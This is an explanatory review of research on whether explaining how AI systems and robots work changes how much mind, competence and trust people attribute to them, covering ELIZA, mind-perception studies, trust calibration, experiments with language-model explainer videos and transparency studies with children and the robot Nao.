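# Does understanding how an AI system works change how agentic, competent and trustworthy people think it is?

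## What people attribute to machines and how their trust is measured

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system judge whether it can plan or feel, how good it is at its task and how far they can depend on it. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these judgments change when people learn how the system works, either from a general description of its parts or from a display of its internal processes as it produces an answer. Their work draws on studies of mind perception, which is how people judge what mental capacities an entity has, and on experiments about when people follow a machine's advice.

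Joseph Weizenbaum gave an early statement of the idea that explaining a program makes it seem less intelligent. In the early 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program at MIT that held typed conversations in English. Many people now call it the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, began from the saying that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that a program may dazzle even an experienced observer, but once somebody explains its inner workings in plain enough language, its "magic crumbles away" and the observer sees a collection of procedures that anyone can follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum hoped his paper would make readers see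 ELIZA this way.

Weizenbaum explained that ELIZA works by simple rules. It scans a sentence for keywords and gives priority to those with a higher rank. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts and rules for reassembling them. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template made up of any words, "you", any words and "me". The program drops the opening and puts "hate" into a stock frame to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle any other verb the same way. When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. Weizenbaum had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist who hears about a boat ride can reply "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, since the patient assumes the reply has a purpose. He thought ELIZA's users made the same kind of assumption, and that the knowledge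 and insight they found in the program were their own contribution.

Weizenbaum did not measure any of this, and one of his later recollections counts against it. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), from the Eliza Archaeology project, reproduces a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In it he described his surprise at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, the psychotherapist version of the program. He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for many months and surely knew it was only a computer program, started conversing with it too. This may count against the hypothesis less than it appears to, because a person can watch a program being written without understanding its rules, and can talk to it with feeling while still thinking it stupid.

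ELIZA's rules fit into a journal article. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, computes each word of its answer using billions of numbers set by a training process, and no programmer wrote the procedures it follows. A reader can learn in a minute that the model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, but that isn't enough to make them think "I could have written that" or to let them work out what the model will say about a tax return. Weizenbaum's condition that each procedure become comprehensible is therefore mostly unmet for the systems people use today. The attributions he wanted to dispel are common enough to matter. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) cites a nationally representative US survey in which 10 percent of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient and 20 percent believed that at least some existing AI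 was.

In 1966, ELIZA's apparent mind and ability rested on the same trick, so explaining it could be expected to lower people's opinion of both. Someone who learns how a modern model works might decide that it has no mind but still reasonably think it is very good at tax law.

### The dimensions of mind perception

Researchers have since measured what people attribute to machines in more detail than Weizenbaum's single label, "intelligent". For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, the respondent, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with gaze, facial expressions and babbling. In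 each survey, respondents answered one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 pairs on a five-point scale. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys.

The researchers averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then looked for capacities whose scores rose and fell together across characters. Two dimensions accounted for almost all the variation. The larger, which they named experience, was the capacity to feel. It accounted for 88 percent of the variation and was clearest in hunger, fear and pain. The other, agency, accounted for 8 percent and covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Respondents saw God as having much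 agency and little experience. According to Ladak and colleagues, they placed Kismet between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl on agency, and roughly level with the dead woman on experience.

People attach different moral consequences to agency and experience. When respondents judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. How painful they would find it to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. Each correlation is based on 13 data points, one per character, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the differences are large. An explanation that lowers a machine's perceived agency might therefore also lower how much people blame it, without changing any worry they have about hurting it.

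Gray and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) includes the text that introduced the robot Kismet to respondents. It says that Kismet "perceives" social signals and delivers "his own signals" back, which already describes the robot as if it had a mind. A mechanistic account, meaning a description of the parts and operations that produce a system's behaviour without reference to beliefs or wishes, would have mentioned cameras, microphones and motors. No respondents read such an account, so the study's results do not show how they would have rated Kismet if they had.

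Other researchers doubt that two dimensions are enough. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, pointed out that each respondent in the original study had judged one capacity across many characters. That design shows how people sort characters, but it is less useful for learning which capacities people think belong together. They instead had each participant judge 40 capacities, for a single character in most of their studies. The first study used a beetle (200 participants) and a robot (205), chosen because people disagree about what either can do, and the last extended the method to 21 entities, including a stapler. All four studies produced three groups of capacities: one related to the body (hunger, pain, tiredness), one to what they called the heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong), and one to the mind (remembering,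 seeing, making choices, working toward a goal). When Weisman and colleagues compared characters instead, they found experience and agency again, even with all 40 capacities. The number of dimensions therefore depends in part on the question people are answering.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions, but with different boundaries. In his first study, 148 participants with usable data each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. Feelings and bodily needs formed a dimension he labelled affect, much like the earlier "experience" dimension. Agency split into "moral and mental regulation", which covered values, obligations, deliberating and choosing, and "reality interaction", which covered perceiving, knowing, remembering and communicating. Under some conditions he found five dimensions.

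The dispute matters for AI research because a finding that an explanation reduced perceived agency means little unless the reader knows which questions the researchers asked. Several of the capacities that count toward agency in the 2007 scheme, including memory and communication, are things a chatbot visibly does. Others, such as self-control and morality, are harder to judge from its behaviour. Learning how a language model works could lower a participant's ratings of one group but not the other, and an average over the whole scale would blur the change. Even items that seem similar can fall into different groups. In the data of Weisman and colleagues, "working toward a goal" goes with seeing and remembering, while "having free will" goes with hunger and pain.

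Ladak and colleagues provide a baseline for how people perceive actual AI products. They showed each of 975 US adults 13 entities drawn at random from a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, and asked for ratings from 0 to 100 on qualities including agency (making plans and exercising self-control) and experience (feeling pain and pleasure). All the AI systems scored above inanimate objects on agency, and the highest, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program Cicero, scored close to a chicken. On experience, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Moral ratings were higher than those for agency or experience, and participants held a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The low experience ratings are a problem for experiments on explanation. If learning how ChatGPT works doesn't reduce the feelings people attribute to it, the reason may be that most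 of them attributed none to begin with.

### Why knowledge of a mechanism should matter

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" people can take to predict what a thing will do. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* illustrates two of them with a clockwork clock. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to work out how the springs and wheels will move, and so that the hands will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes. From the design stance, one skips the physics and reasons that the clock was made to tell the time. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals. A person playing chess against a computer usually takes this third stance and asks what move the machine would want to make. Predicting the move from the physical state of the hardware is possible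 in principle but far too laborious to be practical. Someone who knew the whole program could predict its moves from the design stance, provided the machine was working properly, but for a strong chess program this would also take a huge amount of calculation.

A mechanistic account helps people take the design stance, so it could draw them away from the intentional stance. Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, give the example of an agent looking at a red apple. If the agent is human, an observer supposes that it is hungry. If the observer believes it is a machine, they are more likely to think that somebody programmed it to pick out red objects. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Wiese and colleagues in which people watched a robot move its eyes. The eye movements were the same in both conditions, but participants followed the robot's gaze more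 readily when they believed the movements represented human behaviour than when they believed they were pre-programmed.

Dennett's scheme is mainly about which strategy works. In *On seeing human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain when people anthropomorphise, that is, attribute human characteristics to something that is not human. They proposed three causes. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know a great deal about themselves and other people, and they apply it to unfamiliar things until they acquire more suitable knowledge. The second is the need to understand and predict a thing's behaviour, which they called effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company. A mechanistic account is relevant to the first two. It gives people an alternative to the human model, and if it makes behaviour more predictable, it also reduces their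 need to use that model. The theory gives no reason to expect a mechanistic account to make a lonely person less lonely, which may be part of what happened with DOCTOR.

On either theory, understanding a system should lead people to stop talking about its beliefs and wishes only if that understanding lets them predict its behavior as well for the same effort. ELIZA's rules meet this condition, since a patient reader can use them to work out the reply to a sentence by hand. Being told that a model "predicts the next word" does not, because it tells users almost nothing they want to know about the next answer. A user who fully believes this description may still ask what the model is trying to do, because they have no better way to anticipate its answers.

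There is experimental evidence that people attribute more of a mind to a machine when it is unpredictable. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) first asked students about their own computers. The more often a computer malfunctioned, the more its owner felt that it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students) or behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34 among 63). This fits Dennett's scheme, in which the design stance stops working when a machine no longer does what it was designed to do. But computers that malfunction often may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers next varied predictability alone. Thirty-two people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on the owner when someone pressed snooze.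 Others read that it would do one or the other. When participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the gadgets had minds, intentions and emotions, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69.

The difference is small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The same participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less efficient, at 3.34 against 4.11. They attributed more mind to these gadgets but less competence, so one judgment cannot stand in for the other. Both descriptions of Clocky gave a rule for its behaviour, and neither explained what was inside it. The result therefore connects unpredictability with perceived mind, but it is still an inference that knowing the mechanism leads people to see less mind. In a final study, Waytz and colleagues found that anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and understandable. People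 can therefore feel that they understand a thing by thinking of it as human, as well as by thinking of it as a mechanism. They are also prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, believing that they understand how something works better than they do.

Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, report findings that only partly fit the theory of Epley and colleagues. They showed 353 French speakers photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, in everyday scenes. For each scene, participants moved a slider between a mechanistic and a mentalistic description to show which seemed more plausible. As the theory suggests, people who dislike ambiguity preferred the mentalistic description, which is the more familiar kind. The theory also suggests that people who enjoy effortful thinking would get past that reading to the mechanistic one, but they leaned slightly toward the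 mentalistic one, with correlations of 0.22 for scenes in which iCub interacted with a person and 0.26 for scenes in which it was alone. This weakens the idea that careful thought alone makes people see less of a mind in a machine. It is weaker evidence against Weizenbaum's hypothesis, because the test gave participants no information about how iCub works, so even those who enjoy thinking had none to reason from.

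### The kinds of information people receive

Experiments that "explain the AI" give people quite different kinds of explanation, and the theories above do not predict the same result for all of them.

The most general kind of explanation describes how a type of system works. Participants read or watch an explanation of how language models learn from text and produce it, as in recent experiments that used short videos. Such an explanation applies to all of a system's answers rather than to any particular one. An explanation of an algorithm's procedure is more specific. An applicant might learn that a hiring program scores each application on five criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and ranks the totals. This is closest to what Weizenbaum gave his readers, because a person can follow the steps and may well think "I could have written that". It is likely to lower judgments of competence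 more than attributions of mind, since few people think a scoring formula has a mind in the first place.

Other explanations concern one output at a time. A lending program may report that a short credit history lowered an applicant's score. A language model may write out step-by-step reasoning before its answer. This reasoning is itself model output and may not match the computation behind the answer, even though it looks like a view of the process. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness, and readers can't check it directly from the text alone. Written reasoning is also phrased in the first person and full of words like "wait" and "let me check". If Epley and colleagues are right, such language should bring knowledge about humans to mind and increase anthropomorphism, whereas Weizenbaum expected explanations to reduce it.

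An activation display shows users measurements from inside a neural network. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and weights, look for patterns in these numbers that track some property of the input or the upcoming output. They call such a pattern a feature and usually give it a human-readable name. A display might show a feature as a bar labelled "uncertainty" that rises and falls from one answer to the next. The measurement is mechanistic, but the label often describes it in mental terms, so a user who sees the bar rise may conclude that some numbers have changed or that the model has doubts.

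### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether this information helps people depends on more than whether it makes them like the system better. Trust here means a person's stated or felt willingness to depend on a system, which researchers measure with questionnaires. Reliance is what the person does, usually measured as how often they follow the system's output. Trust and reliance can differ, as when someone says they distrust a navigation app but takes every turn it suggests. Trustworthiness is how reliable the system actually is. Calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's trustworthiness in each case.

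A made-up example shows why the words "case by case" matter. A model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and either follows it or chooses the opposite. She follows 90 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones, so she has some sense of when the model is mistaken. In total she follows 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones, a reliance of 78 percent. She also rejects 14 wrong answers, and on a yes/no question that leaves her with the right one. Her score is therefore 72 plus 14, or 86, compared with the model's 80.

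Then she gets an activation display, finds it impressive and follows the model more. She now accepts 95 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. Her reliance rises to 88 percent and her score drops to 84. Her result can be compared with those of two other imaginary users.

| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Reliance | User's accuracy |
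|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the display | 72 | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| After the display | 76 | 12 | 88% | 84% |
| More selective | 68 | 1 | 69% | 87% |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |

An experimenter who measured only reliance would conclude that the display had worked, and a trust questionnaire might well point to the same conclusion. The selective user relies on the model least of the four and does best. Reliance can also be right on average but badly calibrated. The random user relies on the model 80 percent of the time, which exactly matches its reliability, but she does far worse than the other three because she can't tell which answers to reject.

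The arithmetic holds generally for yes/no questions. If *p* is the share of questions the model gets right, *a* the share of its right answers that the user follows and *b* the share of its wrong answers that she follows, then

reliance = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

An explanation that changes *a* and *b* therefore changes accuracy by *p* times the change in *a*, minus (1 − *p*) times the change in *b*. In the example, the display adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points and removes 0.2 × 30 = 6, so accuracy falls by 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, the user would have had to accept 7.5 percentage points more of the right answers, but she accepted only 5 more.

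The trade-off changes as systems improve. With a model that is right 98 percent of the time, the same change in behaviour raises the user's accuracy from 89.6 to 93.9 percent, because the model makes so few errors that could mislead her. It also doubles the number of errors she accepts, from 0.6 to 1.2 per hundred questions. That is a good trade-off for quiz questions, but it may be a terrible one for drug doses, in which case accuracy alone would be the wrong thing to measure.

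A user can't tell from a general account of how a system works which of its answers are wrong. Unless she learns from it what kinds of question the system tends to fail on, the account will mostly raise or lower *a* and *b* together. Reasons, written reasoning and activation displays change from one answer to the next, so they could raise *a* while lowering *b*. Testing this requires an experiment that includes wrong answers and counts separately how often people follow them.

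## Effects of explaining the machinery on how much mind people see

Weizenbaum expected people to think less of a program once they knew how it worked. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came close to testing this on language models in two experiments. Adults who learned how the models produce text then saw about as much mind in them as adults who had learned nothing. Experiments with children and a robot had different results, apparently because what the children heard did not explain how the robot worked.

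### Adults who watched a video about language models

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 489 US adults online and analysed the answers of 470, after excluding people who rushed through the survey or failed an attention check. They turned away anyone who had programming experience, worked or studied in computer science, or claimed more than "some basic knowledge" of AI. Participants watched one of three videos or no video. The videos had the same narrator, lasted less than five minutes and included the same short account of how models learn from huge amounts of text. The rest of each video presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's three stances.

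In the machine video, the narrator explains that a model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. For example, to continue the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the", the model uses a process called attention to pick up clues from the earlier words. The word "to" makes a place likely, and "summer" narrows down which place. The model then gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach" or "mountains". Because it doesn't always pick the most likely one, the same question can get different answers. The tool video covers what models are useful for and how to phrase requests. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and concludes that models are "social and intelligent beings".

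Afterwards everyone rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 across the other three groups. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had gone beyond what the narrator told them. The machine video did not raise or lower ratings in this way. Chen and colleagues' averages imply that people who watched the machine or tool video gave an average rating of about 2.38, against 2.44 for people who saw no video.

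The overall averages combine three sets of capacities that people rated very differently. The capacities that the researchers called cognitive, which include reasoning, knowing and remembering, averaged 4.60, while the "emotional" ones averaged 1.75 and the physiological ones 1.12. The emotional label is a little misleading, because this set also includes having free will, intentions and beliefs, which many people would count as agency. The companion video raised the cognitive ratings to 5.00, compared with 4.47 among the other participants, and the emotional ratings to 2.15, compared with 1.62. It had no effect on the physiological ratings.

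The machine video did affect other answers. Its viewers felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Viewers of the three videos, taken together, were also surer of their ratings of mental capacities (4.95 against 4.47), even though two of the three groups gave nearly the same ratings as people who saw no video. Tool viewers trusted the models' output most (4.77), and companion viewers, who saw the most mind in the models, trusted it least (4.31).

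Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the videos had the same effects. Ratings of the cognitive capacities were lower than nine months earlier (5.22 versus 5.58), while ratings of the emotional ones barely changed. The researchers suggest that people may have grown more familiar with the technology. Some of the decline may also come from a change in screening. The earlier experiment selected people who said they knew little about AI, while the new one selected people who used language models at most once or twice a week.

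The machine video describes the model partly in human terms. The narrator calls one stage of the process "context understanding", asks viewers to notice which words they "paid attention" to in the summer example, and says that attention in a language model works similarly. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities participants later rated. If Epley and colleagues are right that people anthropomorphise when knowledge about humans comes to mind, this comparison could have offset some of the effect of explaining the mechanism. The narrator also never says that a model lacks understanding or feelings, whereas the companion video's narrator says that models develop empathy and compassion. The two videos were therefore not opposites, because viewers of the machine video had to decide for themselves what the mechanism implied about a model's mind.

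### Children who heard that a robot cannot think

van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, left much less for their participants to work out. They studied 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine, each of whom spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside them and interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard remarks that had nothing to do with robots, such as that fairytales often feature dragons and witches. The other half heard about Nao's limits. After Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, for example, the experimenter explained that robots are machines and that machines don't like or dislike anything. The robot behaved identically in both conditions, and the two sets of remarks were almost equally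 long, at 514 and 512 words.

The experimenter illustrated some of her remarks with demonstrations. When Nao asked whether the child preferred fries or pancakes, she suggested answering "pizza", which Nao could not handle. Later she turned the robot to face the wrong way, and when it carried on, she pointed out that a child would have noticed.

A second researcher then interviewed each child. The table gives the average answers and the share of the variation among children that the remarks accounted for. All the scales had five points except one, which had nine.

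| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Remarks about Nao's limits | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao thinks for itself, chooses, has emotions, knows it is a robot | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
| Nao is a kind of person, remembers, is not fake or machine-like | 3.53 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Human or machine (1 = human, 9 = machine) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 8% |
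| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not a reliable difference) |

These effects are large compared with those in the adult experiment, but they are smaller on questions less closely related to what the experimenter had said. She told the children that Nao can't think for itself, and the interviewer then asked whether Nao can think for itself, so a child who had listened and believed her would say no. Van Straten and colleagues recognised this problem with the first scale in the table and used the second as a check, although the second also asks whether Nao is like a machine, which the experimenter had said several times. When children placed Nao on a line between a picture of people and a picture of a computer, the remarks changed their placement by about one point out of nine, and the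 average stayed nearer to the midpoint than to the machine. The remarks had even less effect on how it had felt to talk to Nao.

Trust fell by 0.44 points from a high starting level. The trust questions were about Nao's character, specifically whether it is honest and whether it could keep a secret. None were about whether it gives correct answers, so the result is weak evidence of whether children would follow its advice. The researchers suggest that some children may have felt Nao had hidden something, since it never mentioned the limits that the experimenter kept pointing out.

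A research assistant in the same room was secretly operating the robot, and the children learned this only after the study. The experimenter's remarks about the computer inside Nao were incomplete, and a child who told Nao a secret would have told the assistant too. In a later experiment with 168 children aged seven to ten, *The wizard and I* (2022), the same research group told some of the children that a person was controlling the robot. These children thought it less autonomous and less humanlike, but they did not think it less alive or feel less as though they were with a person. Nor did they trust it measurably less, even though learning that a person is behind a robot's replies is a better reason to keep secrets from it than learning that it has no feelings.

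The 2022 experiment also varied whether the robot described itself. When it did, children saw it as less similar to themselves, but their trust and closeness again stayed the same.

In the third experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. The researchers had avoided this in 2020 because a robot that describes its own limits seems to know something about itself. Among 276 children aged eight to ten, both trust and closeness fell. Closeness hadn't clearly fallen before, and the change of speaker may explain the difference, but the larger sample may be enough to explain it. In the first experiment, closeness was also slightly lower among children who heard about Nao's limits, but the difference was too small to establish with 144 children.

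The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change. In this analysis, trust fell because children who heard the disclosure saw the robot as less humanlike, and children who saw it as less humanlike trusted it less. Closeness fell for the same reason, and also because children felt less similar to the robot. The analysis can't fully establish this order of causes, because the researchers controlled which children heard the disclosure but not how humanlike each child then found the robot. For example, a child who had taken a dislike to the robot might have given it low ratings on everything.

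*The next best friend* (2021), the doctoral thesis that grew out of this research programme, concludes overall that such disclosures somewhat change how children see and relate to a robot but do not stop them from forming a relationship with it.

### Explaining a mechanism and denying a mind

Children who are told "Nao doesn't feel anything" need only believe it to give a lower rating, because it answers the question the researchers are about to ask. "The rules of this dance are in Nao's computer" describes how the robot works. To give a lower rating based on that statement, children would also need a further premise, for example that things that follow rules in a computer can't feel, which they may not believe.

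Most of the experimenter's 14 remarks in 2020 either denied a capacity directly or gave the mechanism as a reason for denying it, as when she explained that Nao can't invent riddles because robots, like computers, can't think on their own. A few, such as the one about the dance, only described the mechanism. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the denials and the descriptions, but the denials probably caused most of it, because the effects follow the wording of the questions.

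Earlier studies in which children mainly learned about the machinery support this reading. Van Straten and colleagues describe three. In one, Sherry Turkle and colleagues explained a robot's technology to children and let them control it, and the children still felt companionship with it. In another, by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked, but still credited it with feelings and free will. In the third, *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund and colleagues introduced a robot to young children as either a social being or a machine before a ten-minute game. The two groups' stated views of its mental abilities did not differ. The groups showed a few subtle differences in where they looked, and parents in the social condition more often reported that their child had been talkative and not shy with the robot.

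van Straten and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the lack of effect, which is that children see no contradiction between having a mind and being a machine that people build and control. If so, more detail about the wiring would not change their view. But the earlier studies also measured children's views more crudely. Bumby and Dautenhahn relied on group discussions, Turkle's team asked open-ended questions, and Kory Westlund's team offered only two possible answers to each question. A modest drop might have escaped all of them.

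The 168-child experiment is the most informative exception, because children learned how the robot was controlled and changed their views of its autonomy. But they had learned that a person was deciding what the robot did, so they could credit that person with the decisions without having to connect machinery with the absence of a mind. A language model has no hidden operator, so an honest explanation of one can't have this effect.

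As with the children, the adults' ratings moved toward what they had been told about the AI's mind. Companion viewers' ratings rose after they heard a narrator say that language models have social intelligence and compassion. The children had heard an experimenter deny that Nao has thoughts and feelings, and their ratings fell. Machine viewers heard no such claim, apart from some loose talk of understanding and attention, and their ratings did not change.

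None of these experiments separated the effect of learning how a system works from the effect of being told that it has no mind. Doing so would take four groups: one told only how the system works, one told only that it has no mind, one told both and one told neither. If the first and last groups gave the same ratings, that would be evidence against Weizenbaum's hypothesis, at least for systems whose workings people can't follow step by step.

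### Mechanistic descriptions of human decisions

Philosophers have run a related test about people instead of machines. They describe human decisions as the product of earlier causes or brain processes and ask whether the person still acts freely and deserves blame. These judgments are not the same as attributing agency, although in the survey by Gray and colleagues the characters with more agency also seemed to deserve more punishment. The human case is useful because nobody doubts at the start that people have beliefs and reasons. If a mechanistic description made even a human seem less of an agent, that would suggest such descriptions reduce perceived agency in general.

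Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, argued that a mechanistic explanation of an action threatens people's belief in free will only if they take it to mean that other processes cause the action and "bypass" the person's conscious deliberation, plans and decisions. In his view, people think a person acts freely as long as these help to cause the action. Determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, doesn't imply bypassing, because deliberation can be one of the causes. Consistent with this, between two-thirds and four-fifths of participants in surveys that Nahmias ran with colleagues said that people in a deterministic universe act of their own free will. But a description of decisions as nothing but chemistry can easily sound as if the person's reasons play no part.

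One of his experiments also counts against the idea that people exempt human choices from ordinary causation. He asked 99 students to imagine the universe restarting again and again from identical conditions, and to say whether certain events would happen every time. Forty-two said yes for a lightning strike, and 36 said yes for a woman's choice of vanilla ice cream and for her decision to steal a necklace. Only nine thought that the lightning would repeat but the choices would not. Thirty thought that all three events would repeat, and none of them wrote anything implying that the choices were unfree.

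In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias tested an extreme case, a hypothetical brain-imaging technology that predicts a person's decisions perfectly. Most participants did not say that such a technology was impossible, and most thought a person could still have free will even if the brain produced every decision in a fully predictable way. If they had believed in a self separate from the brain, most should have said that the technology was impossible and that it would rule out free will.

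Nichols and Knobe offer another explanation for the conflicting survey results. They found that people asked an abstract question about responsibility overwhelmingly answer that determinism rules it out, while people asked a question that stirs their emotions are much more willing to hold someone responsible. Nahmias objected that their description of the deterministic universe invites a mistake. In that universe, given the past, each decision "has to happen the way that it does", whereas in a second universe decisions don't have to. Readers could take this to mean that people in the first universe have no real alternatives, whatever they think or want. Nahmias has since argued, from statistical analysis of people's answers, that many who seem to reject free will under determinism have misread determinism as bypassing the mind.

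If Nichols and Knobe are right, an abstract lesson about language models might lower people's ratings on a questionnaire but stop influencing them once a conversation moves them emotionally. The children who denied that Nao could think but still felt close to it behaved somewhat like this. On Nahmias's account, the effect of an explanation depends instead on whether the listener takes the mechanism to be how the system thinks or what it does instead of thinking.

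That distinction fits both sets of results well. The machine video presents attention as the way a model understands context, so it offers viewers a mechanism for understanding rather than a replacement for it. The experimenter in the Nao study told children that the robot can't think for itself or choose what to do because the computer inside it determines everything, which is a clear case of bypassing. On Nahmias's view, the first description should not change how much agency people attribute to the system and the second should reduce it, which matches the results. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differed in the participants' age and in the system, and neither was designed to test the idea.

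A general belief may also have little influence on how people judge a particular agent. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) changed people's general beliefs about whether free will exists and found no effect on their moral judgments. Those judgments changed strongly when the researchers changed how capable of choice a specific person seemed. Showing people a video about language models as a class resembles changing a general belief. The remarks about Nao concerned the robot in front of the child, often seconds after it acted, and some came with visible proof that it couldn't do what the child might have assumed.

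### Why the adults' ratings did not fall

The simplest explanation for the adult result is that the ratings had little room to fall. This fits hunger or tiredness well, since the average was 1.12 on a scale that starts at 1, and it fits feelings and intentions fairly well. It does not fit the cognitive capacities, which people who did not see the companion video rated at 4.47. Those ratings could have fallen by more than three points if the video had convinced people that the system lacked these capacities.

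The cognitive ratings may not fall, however. This group of capacities includes "doing computations" and "remembering things", and a viewer who has just learned that a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary has good reason to rate it highly on the first. The same viewer might rate it lower on "reasoning about things", and the group average could then stay the same while ratings for individual capacities moved in opposite directions. Results for each capacity would be more useful than the averages, especially for capacities that a mechanistic account makes less plausible.

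The shortness of the videos can't be the whole explanation, because the companion video was just as short and did change people's ratings. In the robot experiment, 512 words were enough to shift the children a long way. But it may take longer to explain something away than to assert it. The companion video's narrator could simply say that models show empathy, whereas the machine video's narrator had to teach a procedure to people with no background in the subject, who then had to draw their own conclusion from it. In five minutes, a viewer learns little more than that the model predicts the next word. As argued in the previous section, that falls well short of letting them predict what a model will say, so they still have a use for the intentional stance.

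Prior knowledge probably matters more. The researchers screened out experts, but 86 percent of the first study's participants had used ChatGPT at least a few times. Many may already have thought of it as a computer program that works from patterns in text. If so, the machine video mostly confirmed what they believed, and the group that saw no video already held much the same view. The companion message was newer to them: 79 percent had never heard of Replika, which is sold as an AI companion, and 60 percent had never heard of Character.ai. This would explain why only the companion video changed the ratings. It would also make the experiment a poor test of Weizenbaum's claim, which is about observers who do not yet know how the program works. Asking participants beforehand how they think a language model produces its answers would identify those observers.

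Chen and colleagues could also have missed a small effect. They chose a sample size that would probably detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, and the margin of error on the no-video group's average was about ±0.15 points. Their data are hard to reconcile with a very large drop in perceived mind, but a drop of a tenth of a point is quite possible.

### What the machine video did to reliance

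An explanation can change more than how much mind people attribute to a system. In the August 2025 study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were correct. Regardless of whether the answer was correct, the researchers planted a contradiction in the middle of half of the explanations. For example, one answer correctly states that food takes about seven seconds to reach the stomach, but a few sentences later states that it stays in the esophagus for around 30 seconds.

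The videos made almost no difference to overall reliance on Theta, which ranged from 74 percent among those who saw the tool video to 77 percent among those who saw the companion video. Every group relied much less on Theta when its answers were inconsistent. Overall, participants followed 85 percent of the consistent answers but only 62 percent of the inconsistent ones. The gap was wider among those who saw the machine video, at 87 and 57 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

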